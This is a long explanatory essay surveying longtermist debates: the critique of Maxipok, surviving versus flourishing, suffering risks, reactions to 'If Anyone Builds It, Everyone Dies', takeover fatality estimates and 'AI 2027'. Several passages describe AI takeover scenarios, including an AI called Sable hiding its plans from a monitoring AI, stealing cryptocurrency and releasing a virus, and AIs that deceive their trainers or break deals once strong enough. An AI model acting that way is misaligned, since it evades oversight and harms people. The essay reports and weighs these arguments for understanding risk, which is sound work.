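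Bad futures are a worse problem for the view that value has a ceiling. A hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad, so badness probably has no limit even if goodness does. Humanity could reach roughly 10^22 star systems. If a utopia in one solar system is already close to the ceiling, a hell that filled all of those systems would be more than 10^22 times as bad as the utopia is good. Anyone who gives such a hell a probability above one in 10^22 would have to conclude that human survival is bad in expectation, the opposite of what Maxipok's defenders want. People who adopt a ceiling so that tiny probabilities of huge benefits don't dominate their decisions would still have the same problem with huge harms.

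### How much better the best futures could be

The remaining defence is that the best use of matter and energy may produce vastly more value than nearly anything else people are likely to do with them. This argument needs neither convergence nor a ceiling. MacAskill and Assadi call whatever the best use produces "valorium". If pleasure is all that matters, valorium might be the computing material that yields the most pleasure per joule. A civilisation that made valorium would have an enormously good future, and any other would achieve almost nothing by comparison. Their precise test is whether the likely positive uses of resources, excluding those near the top, average less than a thousandth of the value of the best ones.

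Valuable outcomes have to be compared with what future people are likely to do, rather than with all possible arrangements of matter. Nearly all of those arrangements are worthless, but nearly all of them also fail to be working cars, and General Motors still makes cars.

The evidence from human experience is mixed. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy. In one survey, more than half of the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But our sense of light, sound and weight is roughly logarithmic, meaning that each equal step in sensation takes a larger increase in the stimulus than the last, and pleasure may work the same way. These findings could be consistent if pleasure levels off within one kind of experience while some kinds are far better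 than others.

The paper also offers readers a choice between ten years as good as the best experiences of their lives, and three days of the best experience possible for any being, followed by a neutral existence for the rest of the ten years. Ten years is about 1,200 times as long as three days, so people who prefer the ten years are implying that the best possible experience is less than about 1,200 times as good as their own best. They may lack imagination, since evolution didn't select for making people as happy as possible. An animal can lose its whole reproductive future in a minute but can't gain anything comparable in that time, which may be why agony comes so much more easily than bliss.

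The two philosophers are agnostic about valorium. I find this the most plausible of the three defences because it allows for foolish and selfish future people, and even for the temples.

### Divided resources and uncertain theories

Even if valorium exists, different groups may control different parts of the universe. If the groups that want to produce valorium control 30% of the resources, the future will achieve roughly 30% of its potential, which falls in neither of Dichotomy's clusters. Other shares would give other percentages, and individuals might divide their own budgets in the same way. Slightly increasing the share held by groups with better values would improve the future, even if it prevented no catastrophe.

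A reader on the EA Forum replied that this depends on the number of groups. If a few blocs divide space, one bloc's values can make a large difference to the total. If millions of groups do, their successes and failures average out, so most surviving futures have nearly the same value and nobody can do much to change it. Surviving until the division would then matter most. This is a good reply, and the paper doesn't estimate the number of groups.

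MacAskill and Assadi also argue from uncertainty about whether societies converge and how good the best things can be. Averaging a distribution with two peaks and one that is spread out evenly leaves plenty of probability on futures of middling value. They concede that this argument is too simple, because if the best futures would be far better in the case where Dichotomy is true, that case could dominate the average even if its probability is modest.

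Valorium might have this effect under some ways of comparing moral theories. But someone who takes seriously a theory on which the best use of resources is a thousand times better than ordinary ones should also consider a theory on which it is a hundred thousand times better. Unless they think the second theory is at least a hundred times less likely, it has more influence on the average, and a theory with an even larger multiple can outweigh it in turn. The expected value then has no finite limit, which is a reason to distrust this way of averaging but doesn't make Dichotomy false.

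### What could last

Trajectory impact also requires that something other than a catastrophe can have lasting effects. Perhaps only extinction has permanent effects, since empires fall and morals change. The two philosophers point out that this would support a narrower rule instead of Maxipok, namely to maximise the chance that some civilisation of human origin survives. Preventing an AI takeover would not be a priority under that rule, because the AI systems would continue the civilisation even if they killed everyone.

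They also expect that some arrangements will last. By "lock-in" they mean that civilisation enters a state, or begins to slide towards one, that it is extremely unlikely ever to leave. They consider lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction, and describe two ways it could happen:

1. AGI could enforce a constitution or a ruler's wishes indefinitely. Unlike human officials, digital agents can copy themselves exactly, keep backups in many places, and reload an earlier version to check that their goals haven't drifted.
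2. Groups could divide up space and then keep what they have. The distances between stars are enormous, so a group that holds a star system might be able to defend it against a much stronger attacker. The original division of territory would then settle which values govern each part of the universe.

Events before AGI could also matter. A dictator who expects to stay in power for ten years might use those years to secure another twenty, build AGI in that time, and then rule forever. The forum post *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* adds that if AI progress is continuous and fairly fast, some people will have time to plan how to control a superintelligence before governments can adapt.

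Neither mechanism is certain. A Forum commenter doubted that an AI ruler's goals would stay fixed, because new evidence could change the meaning of the concepts used to express them. Checking against a backup would preserve a goal's wording, but an AI that had learned a great deal since the backup was made might apply the same words differently.

The practical proposal is to work on "grand challenges", events in which people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. Forethought, the research organisation that published the paper, gives examples in its summary, *Against Maxipok*, such as the legal rights of digital minds, the division of resources in space, and the control of powerful AI by one company or country. Some decisions could also wait. For example, treaties could lapse unless governments renew them, and countries could postpone claims to other star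 systems.

### Surviving and flourishing

The dispute built on *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), a set of essays published five months earlier. MacAskill expresses the expected value of the future as the product of two factors. "Surviving" is the probability that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century. "Flourishing" is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids that loss, as a percentage of the best future it could feasibly achieve. MacAskill estimates Surviving at about 80% and Flourishing at about 10%.

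On those figures, eliminating the risk of catastrophe would raise the future's expected value from 8% to 10% of the maximum. Making every surviving future ideal would raise it from 8% to 80%, a gain 36 times as large. The last two rows of this table repeat the calculation for people much more pessimistic about survival.

| Surviving | Flourishing | Gain from certain survival | Gain from perfect flourishing | Ratio |
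|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 2% | 72% | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25% | 90.25% | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01% | 98.01% | 9,801 |
| 10% | 10% | 9% | 9% | 1 |
| 20% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 0.25 |

The two gains are equal when the two factors are equal. So for someone who accepts MacAskill's 10% for Flourishing, survival is the larger problem only if they put the chance of catastrophe above 90%. A high p(doom) isn't enough to show that survival is the larger problem unless the person also thinks that surviving futures will mostly be good.

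The table compares complete solutions, which nobody has. MacAskill thinks the best argument against working on Flourishing is that it is hard to improve, and he claims only that the two kinds of work have roughly similar priority. One argument for working on Flourishing is that very few people are thinking about how to divide the galaxy, whereas most already want to avoid being killed. Another is that a world that has only just escaped catastrophe is likely to be badly run, so the futures that risk reduction saves may be worse than average.

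*No Easy Eutopia*, which Fin Moorhouse wrote with MacAskill for the same series, defends the low figure for Flourishing. It defines a "mostly-great" future as one that achieves at least half the value of the best feasible future. Moorhouse and MacAskill claim that only a narrow range of futures would qualify unless people deliberately aimed for one, even with universal abundance and freedom. They note that many past societies that kept slaves or subjugated women didn't see that they were doing anything wrong, and that today's world may be making a comparable mistake with the tens of billions of animals that live in misery on farms each year.

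A future society could fail in similar ways without noticing. It might own digital minds as property, or give them votes and so hand them control. It might fill the galaxy with blissful machines when friendship and knowledge were what mattered, or the other way round. It might stay in one solar system when it could have settled billions.

The essay treats value as a product of such factors, so one very low score makes the total low. If a future scores 95% on four factors and 10% on a fifth, the product is only 8%. On this model, a world could seem wonderful to its inhabitants and still miss most of the value that was possible. The choice to multiply partly builds in this conclusion, because averaging the factors would put the same future at 78%. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their view isn't intuitively obvious. It implies that a 60% chance of a near-best future, with a 40% chance of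 extinction, would be better than many futures that most people would call utopia, even if those were certain.

### The reply that a weaker Dichotomy survives

One long reply on the EA Forum argued that the January paper attacks too strong a claim. The commenter said that Maxipok is a heuristic, so it can't be false and should be judged by how often it gives good advice compared with other rules people could follow. The commenter also said that the paper's exact version is much stronger than anything they had accepted, even when broadly persuaded by Maxipok, and that it needs an implausibly strong form of Dichotomy to support it.

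The commenter proposed a weaker claim, that most lock-ins that would predictably move civilisation away from the best outcomes would leave it less than 10% as good as it would have been without them. Lock-ins that bad would count as existential catastrophes, so Maxipok already covers them. The commenter accepted the division of space among good and bad groups as a real exception.

I think much of the paper doesn't refute the weaker form. A dictator who ignores morality, or a galaxy full of temples, might well achieve less than 10% of the future's potential, and then preventing either would be ordinary existential risk reduction. *No Easy Eutopia* even supports the commenter's view, since it implies that many comfortable-looking futures would lose most of their potential. If those losses are permanent and exceed 90%, much of MacAskill's Flourishing problem is a Surviving problem. The remaining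 disagreement is about losses like the 5% in the world-government case, and about how many groups will divide the universe.

The same commenter complained that showing better actions exist doesn't help anyone find them. The paper lists promising projects but doesn't show that pursuing them would do more good than following Maxipok. Another reader worried that although the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world, they are much less likely to agree about which values should shape it.

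A reader of Forethought's summary objected to both sides. The reader argued that Maxipok depends on people knowing how to reduce existential risk, yet people can't agree whether to stop AI development or to continue it and solve alignment before someone less careful builds a dangerous system.

### The Existential Choices debate

EA Forum users had spent a week in March 2025 debating nearly the same choice. They voted on whether the next available worker or donation would do more good by reducing the chance of "our" extinction or by improving the futures in which "we" survive. Tremlett (2025), in *Discussion Thread*, defined "we" as all intelligent life that originates on Earth, including digital minds.

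Under this definition, it would not count as extinction if AI killed every human and went on to settle the galaxy. Matthew Barnett therefore thought extinction extremely unlikely over the next several decades. Owen Cotton-Barratt counted work on AI risk almost entirely as a way of improving futures in which "we" survive, so he voted against prioritising extinction. William Kiely chose to ignore the definition and voted the other way. Greg Colbourn expected AI to wipe out humanity soon unless people prevented it, and thought the AI wouldn't matter morally. People who were very worried about AI could end up at either end of the scale.

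Many people favoured preventing extinction because they saw no reliable way to improve the far future. Nick Laing asked for an example of work from 20 years ago that was aimed specifically at the future and still matters now. Tremlett, another voter, thought that visions of the future that seemed unobjectionable a century ago would probably look bad today, and that this is a reason not to impose a new one. Ozzie Gooen pointed out that capturing 5% more of the universe for utilitarian aims means leaving 5% less for everyone else.

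On the other side, Derek Shiller argued that many kinds of people already have reasons to fear extinction, but few are considering how to reach a worthwhile future. Another user replied that nearly every political movement is trying to improve humanity's future. Shiller agreed, but thought that most of them assume the world will keep working much as it has for the past 50 years.

The comments show voters' reasons but not how common each one was, because explaining a vote was optional. A user called jackva thought the whole exercise was a mistake because few projects help with only one of the two goals, so settling the question would change little. Jackva also thought that debating in public whether to trade extinction against other losses makes effective altruists look out of touch.

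### Futures worse than extinction

Some voters doubted that survival would be good. John Salter expected the far future, on its current course, to be bad on average, so he thought reducing extinction risk would only produce more of it. Charlie Harrison feared that people would treat digital minds the way they now treat farm animals.

These fears concern suffering risks, or s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an enormous scale. People with quite different moral views can share them. Negative utilitarians hold that reducing suffering is the only thing that matters in itself. Others think happiness matters too, but agony matters more. Michael St Jules, an independent researcher, sees no value in creating future beings for their own sake, but thinks their welfare matters if they will exist, and there could be astronomically many of them. An ordinary utilitarian could also share these fears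 for a purely factual reason, if they expect the future to contain more misery than happiness.

Whether someone thinks survival is good can depend on how much weight they give to suffering. Suppose that half of all surviving futures are very good, some are hells with as much misery as the good ones have happiness, and the rest are worth nothing. If misery and happiness count equally, survival is good in expectation as long as fewer than 50% of the futures are hells. The limit falls to 12.5% if misery counts four times as much, to 5% if it counts ten times as much, and to zero for a strict negative utilitarian.

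Those two weights come from a footnote in *Better Futures*, where MacAskill estimates that, given uncertainty about ethics, bads should count about four to ten times as much as the corresponding goods. MacAskill still suspects, but is "far from certain", that pursuing good futures is generally the higher priority. People seem less likely to create terrible things than to miss chances to create good ones, and researchers have found it very hard to identify work that reliably reduces s-risks.

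Hells are also a problem for Maxipok. A policy might lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point but raise the chance of an astronomical hell by half a point. OK outcomes would become half a point more likely, so the policy would pass Maxipok's test. But if the hell is as bad as an OK future is good, the policy gains nothing, and if suffering counts four times as much, it does great harm. Maxipok puts extinction and hell in the same category, although the difference between them may be larger than the difference between extinction and utopia.

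One Forum reader thought such futures very unlikely, because people whose lives are worse than death could choose to die. The reader made an exception for cases where someone deliberately creates suffering to threaten altruists. But a battery hen can't choose to die, and the owner of a digital mind might not give it that option either.

Colbourn asked Salter why someone with these views wouldn't try to make extinction more likely. Salter answered that doing so would be hard without breaking good rules, such as not lying and not killing people. St Jules added that they could instead argue openly against work to prevent extinction, which wouldn't break such rules.

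### The 2026 polls on suffering risks

Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that tries to build compassion for all sentient beings into AI systems, polled EA Forum users about s-risks on 30 July 2026 (Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh, *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II*). A panel of 14 researchers had already answered most of the questions privately. One statement in the poll was that s-risk work in AI is more important at the margin than existential risk (x-risk) work. A note explained that this was about where to spend the next dollar, not which problem is larger.

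Answers ran from −5 for strong disagreement to +5 for strong agreement. Forum voters averaged −1.2 and the panel averaged +1.2. CaML's *What is the Alignment Community Thinking?* reports that this was the widest gap between the two groups on any statement. Both groups doubted that s-risk research was on track. Only 3 of the 73 Forum users who voted on that statement agreed, and the average vote was −2.0. Some respondents said the field has few workable research directions and no clear way to tell whether it is making progress.

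The panel was too small and too unusual to show that the gap reflects a disagreement between experts and amateurs. Its 14 members' answers on this statement had a standard deviation of 3.2, which gives a standard error of about 0.86. Even a randomly chosen panel of that size could easily have averaged +1.2 if researchers as a whole were evenly divided.

The panel was not a random sample. Howie Lempel, commenting on the results, counted about five members who mainly study animal welfare or digital sentience, another who works on astronomical suffering, and at least one more who is unusually focused on suffering. That is about half the panel, and Lempel doubted that anyone would say close to half of core alignment researchers work on these topics. If those seven had averaged +3.6, the other seven would have averaged −1.2, the same as on the Forum. CaML had said in its caveats that the panel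 was probably more interested in s-risks than the wider field, and it agreed with Lempel that this warning belonged at the top.

The Forum's voters were also self-selected, and they didn't all understand the questions the same way. Vasco Grilo complained that the wording was so vague that reasonable definitions could move an answer from strong disagreement to strong agreement. A middle score could mean either a considered neutral view or no idea at all. Because this statement includes the words "at the margin", someone might think s-risks are the greatest danger of all and still vote −5 if they can't think of anything useful to spend the next dollar on.

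## The book "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" and how others worried about AI received it

MacAskill's case for working on flourishing starts from an 80% chance that humanity gets through this century without losing nearly everything of value. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think the chance of survival would be close to zero if anyone built superintelligence with methods like today's. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the oldest AI safety organisation, and Soares is its president. On April Fool's Day 2022, Yudkowsky announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity" because, he said, humanity was not going to solve alignment or even try very hard (Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, he and Soares ask the general public to demand a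 worldwide halt.

### The argument of the book

The argument begins with how companies make AI, which they grow rather than design. A training program repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers inside a neural network until the outputs score well. Nobody chooses the individual numbers or can read the system's goals from them. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of the authors, wrote in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that researchers have almost no ability to understand an AI's drives, even months or years later.

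The next premise is that training does not reliably produce the goals its trainers wanted. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which selected humans for spreading their genes but gave them hunger, lust and a taste for status, so that many people now use contraception and some take vows of celibacy. They also imagine Mink, a chatbot that a company trains to keep users chatting. The blogger Scott Alexander retells its possible futures in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* (2025). In the simplest, a superintelligent Mink cages people and makes them chat all day. In a more complicated version, it prefers artificial chat partners and kills the humans. In another, it prefers strings of nonsense, because they set off its engagement detector more strongly than conversation does, much as opioids affect people. While Mink is weak, it shows none of these preferences, because pleasant behaviour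 keeps the company happy.

Bensinger says the case doesn't rest on evolution. Selecting a mind for success tends to produce many conflicting drives that happen to balance out during training. Developers then patch the bad behaviour without finding its cause, so a safeguard may fail, for example, when a user switches to Portuguese.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue, as Bostrom did, that a superintelligence with goals of its own would have both a reason to displace humanity and the ability to do it. Its factories might kill everyone as a side effect, for example by boiling the oceans with waste heat. The book illustrates how an AI could displace humanity with a story about one called Sable, which a company runs on all its computers for 16 hours to solve hard mathematics problems. Sable learns to hide its plans from the smaller AI that monitors it, and slips them into an update of the company's public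 chatbot. Copies of the chatbot steal cryptocurrency, rent computers and recruit people who think Sable is their boyfriend. Sable then releases a virus that seems like a mild cold but causes cancer a month later. Desperate for cures, the world gives Sable more and more computing power. Everyone dies once Sable can keep its power supply running without people.

The last premise is that there is no second try. Engineers normally learn from failures, but nobody would survive this one to learn from it. Testing weaker AI isn't enough, because an AI that can't yet take over may behave differently once it can. Bensinger compares this to a general who gets one new soldier a day. Adding the soldiers slowly doesn't prevent a coup, and the general's loyalty while the army is too small for a coup is poor evidence of loyalty once it is large enough.

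The book's title leaves out some conditions. According to *Book Review*, a review on the forum LessWrong, the authors mean superintelligence built "under anything like present conditions using anything close to current techniques". The reviewer agreed with them but wanted to add "probably" before "dies".

### What Yudkowsky and Soares want done

Yudkowsky and Soares want the leading countries to ban further AI progress by treaty. Inspectors would monitor every large cluster of GPUs, the chips that train AI, and anyone who owned about ten or more would need a licence. The treaty would also outlaw research into more efficient training, because such research would let small clusters do what only large ones can do now. If a rogue state built AI anyway, they say, the other countries should bomb its data centres, even if it threatened nuclear retaliation. They expect the ban to last for decades,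 and suggest using the time to enhance human intelligence so that smarter people can work on alignment. They ask politicians to signal that they are open to a treaty, and everyone else to talk, protest and vote.

Alexander thought this was roughly how countries already handle nuclear weapons, and that it was a proportionate response if the premises are true. He didn't doubt that major powers could enforce a ban they all wanted, but he would have liked to read more about how to get them to want one.

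### Whether weaker AI could help first

In *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025), Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, called the first two parts of the book the best available explanation of the risk for a general audience. He is sympathetic to the claim that superintelligence would kill everyone if someone built it with current techniques in a world like today's. But he thinks the world may be very different by then, because powerful but weaker AI may have been in use for years and researchers may be much more used to AIs that misbehave. Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion that everyone dies anyway depends on the premise that none of this changes the outcome. Shlegeris rejects that premise and complains that Yudkowsky and Soares say almost nothing about it in the book. In another review, *More Was Possible* (2025), Collier also found premises that they hadn't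 fully explained.

MacAskill made a similar objection in a short review, which Bensinger quotes. MacAskill thinks humans don't have to align a superintelligence unaided. They could align a system slightly below human level, use it to help align the next one, and repeat the process for increasingly capable systems with the help of a vast supply of AI labour.

Bensinger, paraphrasing a conversation with a MIRI colleague, described the progress that humans and such assistants would make as "basically none". An AI might admit that it was stumped, clearly fail to make progress, or be confidently wrong and lead people into disaster. An AI clever enough to do the job could probably also notice that its goals differ from ours and that helping is against its interests.

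*The title is reasonable*, a LessWrong post by Raemon (2025), defended the book. In the comments, Shlegeris's colleague Ryan Greenblatt imagined a million AIs, all somewhat smarter than humans, each doing the equivalent of 100 years' work on alignment. Oliver Habryka, who helps to run LessWrong, doubted that anyone could get that much work out of AI without slowing development first. Greenblatt later estimated that a fiftieth of that labour, about 100,000 AIs each doing 20 years' work, would remove most of the risk. Habryka still disagreed, but found this much less implausible. Greenblatt admitted that he hadn't properly analysed whether alignment could keep up with capabilities, and expected that doing so would raise his estimate of the risk.

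Neither side has measured how hard alignment is or how much of it AI could do. MacAskill asked how anyone could be so confident that all this work won't be enough. Someone replied by asking how anyone could be confident that it would be, which is the better question for a government deciding whether to allow the attempt. But not knowing whether help will arrive in time is a reason to think the risk is large, not a reason to be nearly certain of disaster.

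### Whether the danger would arrive suddenly

Alexander puts his own p(doom) below 25% and calls himself a boring moderate. He disliked the Sable story because it depends on a new technique, "parallel scaling", that makes one AI far more capable almost overnight. Such a jump skips the years in which many competing AIs improve gradually and companies have a chance to catch some of them plotting. Alexander had worked on *AI 2027*, a scenario with that kind of gradual progress. He wrote that if Yudkowsky and Soares think a jump is likely, it is their main disagreement with everyone else and they should spend more time defending it.

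Bensinger replied that the story doesn't need an explosive takeoff, since Sable stalls at around human ability. The 16-hour run was based on the behaviour of OpenAI's o3 model, which had just made a large advance on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning. He suggested the Riemann hypothesis as a good guess for the next such milestone.

He also thinks gradual progress would hardly improve the odds, just as driving off a 200-foot cliff instead of a 2,000-foot one would probably still kill you. Even people who expect gradual progress aren't certain of it. Paul Christiano, who did much to popularise the idea, gave a sudden takeoff a 30% chance in 2018. He later said he might raise that to 50% if he lost a bet with Yudkowsky about AI's progress in mathematics, which he did lose.

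Shlegeris had a smaller complaint about the same scene. He thinks a company would increase the computing power in steps, if only for practical reasons, but he expects the company to be so careless that it would probably lose control anyway.

Alexander also criticised the book's choice of which doubts to answer. People hear about many possible disasters, from falling sperm counts to dying insects, and can't reorganise society for every risk of 5 or 10%. Fear of overpopulation led governments to sterilise millions of people by force. But early in 2020, experts called worries about COVID speculative until it was too late to prepare. Alexander wanted an argument for why AI should be an exception to the usual wait-and-see approach. Part of his own answer was that people can't easily react after the fact to something that can outthink them.

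### What today's chatbots show about superintelligence

In his 2025 review, MacAskill distinguished imperfect alignment from catastrophic misalignment, accepting that AIs often fail to do what users want but seeing much less evidence that they would try to take over. He added that a misaligned AI might be averse to risk and prefer a deal with humans to an uncertain coup. Bensinger answered that such an AI would prefer a deal only while a coup was the riskier choice. A powerful AI might consider it more dangerous to leave humans in charge, he argued, since they could build a rival. It would also have no incentive to keep its side of a deal once it could win.

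The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes agreed with about 90% of the book, according to *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In *Sympathy for both sides of the egregious misalignment debate* (June 2026), he says there are good reasons to strongly expect superintelligence to be ruthless and scheming, unless someone makes a technical breakthrough. He also sees good reasons to believe that existing techniques are adequate for large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, and may well remain so. These views are compatible because he doesn't expect LLMs to become superintelligent.

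LLMs begin by imitating human writing, which Byrnes believes can pass on human niceness. He expects an AI that learns by pursuing rewards to be ruthless about it, so that "be helpful" becomes "come across as helpful". He objects that Yudkowsky and Soares treat chatbots as proof that alignment is completely unsolved. Chatbots are nice and obedient in some contexts, and mean, defiant or weird in others, which suggests that future models might scheme, but not that they definitely will. Byrnes also suspects that the breakthrough is easier to find than Yudkowsky and Soares say, though he hasn't found it, and he considers attempts to delay superintelligence mostly hopeless.

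He also criticises LLM researchers. Many expect future models to keep building new knowledge for ever without human help, but don't say how. The models would need some test of whether they were right, and the more they trained to pass it, the more their inherited niceness would give way to maximising the score.

So Byrnes's compromise depends heavily on LLMs falling short. One commenter thought enough reward-based training of a similar network could produce an agent capable of takeover. Byrnes replied that developers could still try many precautions, such as limiting that kind of training. But he called himself only "vaguely sympathetic" to people who think such precautions might be enough, and said he had no strong opinion.

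### Whether a smaller risk calls for a different remedy

In a comment on Bensinger's post, MacAskill described the risk of takeover as high but not extremely high, between 1 and 40%, and said he had given a range of 1 to 10% on a podcast. He favours "everything and the kitchen sink", meaning many technical and political measures that each help a little, including ways to slow an intelligence explosion. In his review, he had called the proposed ban extremely unlikely, a distraction, and possibly harmful. He argued that if it stopped the leading companies, the laggards could catch up, and more companies would then be racing if development resumed before anyone had solved alignment.

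He was also thinking of a conversation in which he tried to interest someone who could have doubled the philanthropic money for AI safety. The person was annoyed because they equated AI safety with stopping AI, which they thought was a dumb idea.

Bensinger had taken the review to mean that governments should let the race happen. MacAskill said he did not believe this at all, and that he supported monitoring chips and having the option to slow down. Bensinger conceded that he had been overconfident in his reading. In another comment, MacAskill favoured a "Pause at human-level".

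In a tweet that Raemon quotes, Soares complained that critics keep calling him overconfident when they should be telling the world to stop. He found it weird for people to say that the technology they are making has a 25% chance of killing everyone without adding that the world would be better off if everyone, including them, were made to stop. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, replied to Raemon that a risk above 20% is far easier to defend than one above 98%, and is enough to support many of the book's conclusions. Another commenter, Drake Thomas, explained why so much agreement goes unspoken. Thomas tells people who already fear AI that muddling through has some chance of working, and tells people who merely find AI exciting that it is insanely dangerous.

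### How far takeover is from everyone dying

Even if AI takes over, it might not kill everyone. Transformer's *Book Review* pointed out that humans keep monkeys around, and found that Yudkowsky and Soares had no compelling explanation of why. Greenblatt made a rough estimate in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, defining takeover as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all power, and extinction as every human being dead within 300 years as a result.

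He agrees that an AI's industrial expansion would kill everyone if it had no motive to spare them. But sparing them would be cheap. It would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and cost well under a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually use. So a very slight motive might be enough, such as a trace of concern for humans left over from training, or a deal with aliens who care about them. Greenblatt thinks there is an 85% chance of at least a slight motive, and a 20% chance that it wouldn't suffice, for example because several AIs were racing each other. The chance that people are protected is then

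0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68

After some adjustments he puts the chance of extinction from industrial expansion at 15%. He adds the danger that AIs kill people to win or keep power, and a smaller chance that they actively want to kill them, which brings the total to about 25%. If humanity survives, he expects about 35% of people to die, so the expected share of living people who die is

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.5

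Shlegeris has put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. Combining this with Greenblatt's figures gives an illustration:

| Outcome | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No takeover | 1 − 0.35 | 65% |
| Takeover, with some human survivors | 0.35 × 0.75 | 26% |
| Takeover, then extinction | 0.35 × 0.25 | 9% |

The expected death toll is 17.5% of the people now alive, or about 1.4 billion. These numbers combine two people's guesses, one covering the next ten years and the other the three centuries after a takeover, so they aren't anyone's forecast. But they show that someone can fear takeover a great deal and still put the probability of extinction at only about a tenth of the roughly 95 to 99% that Alexander attributes to MIRI.

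Others dispute Greenblatt's estimate. One reader gave no more than a 10 to 15% chance that the AI would have even a slight motive to spare humans, because developers who could make it care about humans would probably have prevented the takeover too. On that view, most takeovers would end in extinction. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, expected either relatively few deaths or extinction, since people would fight back rather than stand by while factories covered the Earth. Shlegeris added that an AI barely able to win might have to kill more people than a vastly stronger one.

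Greenblatt doesn't think disagreements of this size should change what most people do. Even if some people survived, they might live in shelters beside a ruined biosphere, and humanity would have lost control of its future. For a longtermist, nearly all the value would probably be lost whether or not anyone survived. The difference matters far more to someone who cares only about people alive today.

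### Whether the authors speak for a loud minority

In October 2026, Olvera described the people who think AI is more than 50% likely to wipe out all of humanity as one wing of AI safety, and said they don't speak for most of it. This definition is strict enough to exclude someone who is certain that AI will take over but accepts Greenblatt's estimate of a 25% chance that a takeover would cause human extinction.

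She reports that people in her own circles, when asked about doom, talk about specific worries such as power grids or bioweapons. She also notes that narrow technical research makes up much of Coefficient Giving's AI grants and that MacAskill found the book disappointing. The grants are weak evidence, since a person can work on chip security because they expect to die. The reviews fit her claim better, because Alexander, Shlegeris and MacAskill all give figures below 50%. Byrnes also says that "almost everyone who works on or studies LLMs" disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares. But a February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders is a better guide to the proportions than a handful of reviews.

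It is easier to show that the wing is prominent. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) responded to critics who say their company's work will destroy the world. They found no single text that unifies the AI safety community, so they focused on Yudkowsky, whom they called the community's central figure, and on his book.

Olvera also makes a more serious accusation. She grants that some of the wing truly believe the odds are 50% or higher, but thinks more of them believe the odds are lower and convey certainty to spur action. She bases this on "many conversations" but gives no names, quotations or numbers from them. Alexander, who has himself argued with Yudkowsky and Soares, finds MIRI cagey about its exact probability but thinks it honestly believes its position. Nanda thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are overconfident but acting reasonably given their beliefs.

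There could also be an innocent explanation for what Olvera heard, since people may leave out the same conditions the title does. Suppose an activist is 95% sure that superintelligence would kill everyone if someone built it with current techniques, but sees only a 40% chance that anyone will. The activist's overall estimate is 0.95 × 0.4, or 38%. They could sincerely sound certain on a stage and much less certain over dinner.

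## The exchange between the authors of "AI 2027" and of "AI as Normal Technology"

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a company might get from unreliable AI assistants to superintelligence in under three years. Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and Eli Lifland is a prize-winning forecaster. AI improves step by step in their story, which Scott Alexander helped to write before he criticised the sudden jump in Yudkowsky and Soares's. In the same month, April 2025, the Knight First Amendment Institute published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They also expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades, as electricity did.

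The columnist Ezra Klein used "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology" to represent two different outlooks on AI, according to Programmable Mutter's *Understanding AI as a social technology*.

### How AI research speeds itself up in "AI 2027"

OpenBrain, a fictional company, focuses on building AI that can help with AI research. "AI 2027" measures this help with a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that the company improves its algorithms as much in a week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. Better algorithms account for about half of AI progress, and more computing power for the rest.

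In *AI 2027*, AI multiplies the speed of the company's research by 1.5 in early 2026 and by 3 in January 2027. In March 2027 the company creates Agent-3, which codes better than any human, and runs 200,000 copies of it. The copies do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders, each sped up thirtyfold. But research goes only four times as fast as it would without AI, because somebody still has to choose good experiments and wait for the results. So the company trains Agent-3 to choose experiments too. The multiplier reaches 10 by the middle of the year, according to a summary of *AI 2027* on the EA Forum, and misaligned superintelligence follows by the end of the year.

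The authors accept that this loop leads to superintelligence only if there is enough room left for improvement. Suppose the cost of training a model of a given ability halves every year. With a multiplier of 100, it would halve every 3.65 days. But if only five to ten more halvings were possible, the AIs would use them up in 18 to 37 days, and progress would then level off.

OpenBrain's safety team can't tell whether Agent-3 has become more honest or just better at lying. China has stolen Agent-2, its predecessor, and the race with China makes it harder to slow down. "AI 2027" has two endings, a "race" that ends in extinction and a more hopeful "slowdown".

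In an AXRP interview (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026), Lifland said he and his coauthors chose what they thought most likely on the big questions, such as timing and misalignment, but had to fill in many details that were individually unlikely. He thought they had given the particular goals of the scenario's AIs a probability of perhaps 10 or 20%.

### How the authors changed their dates

The title made the forecast look firmer than it was. The authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but their medians, the dates by which they gave it a 50% chance, were later. By AGI they meant AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a higher bar than most human work. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), from the organisation behind the scenario, gives the history of two authors' medians:

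| Date of the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

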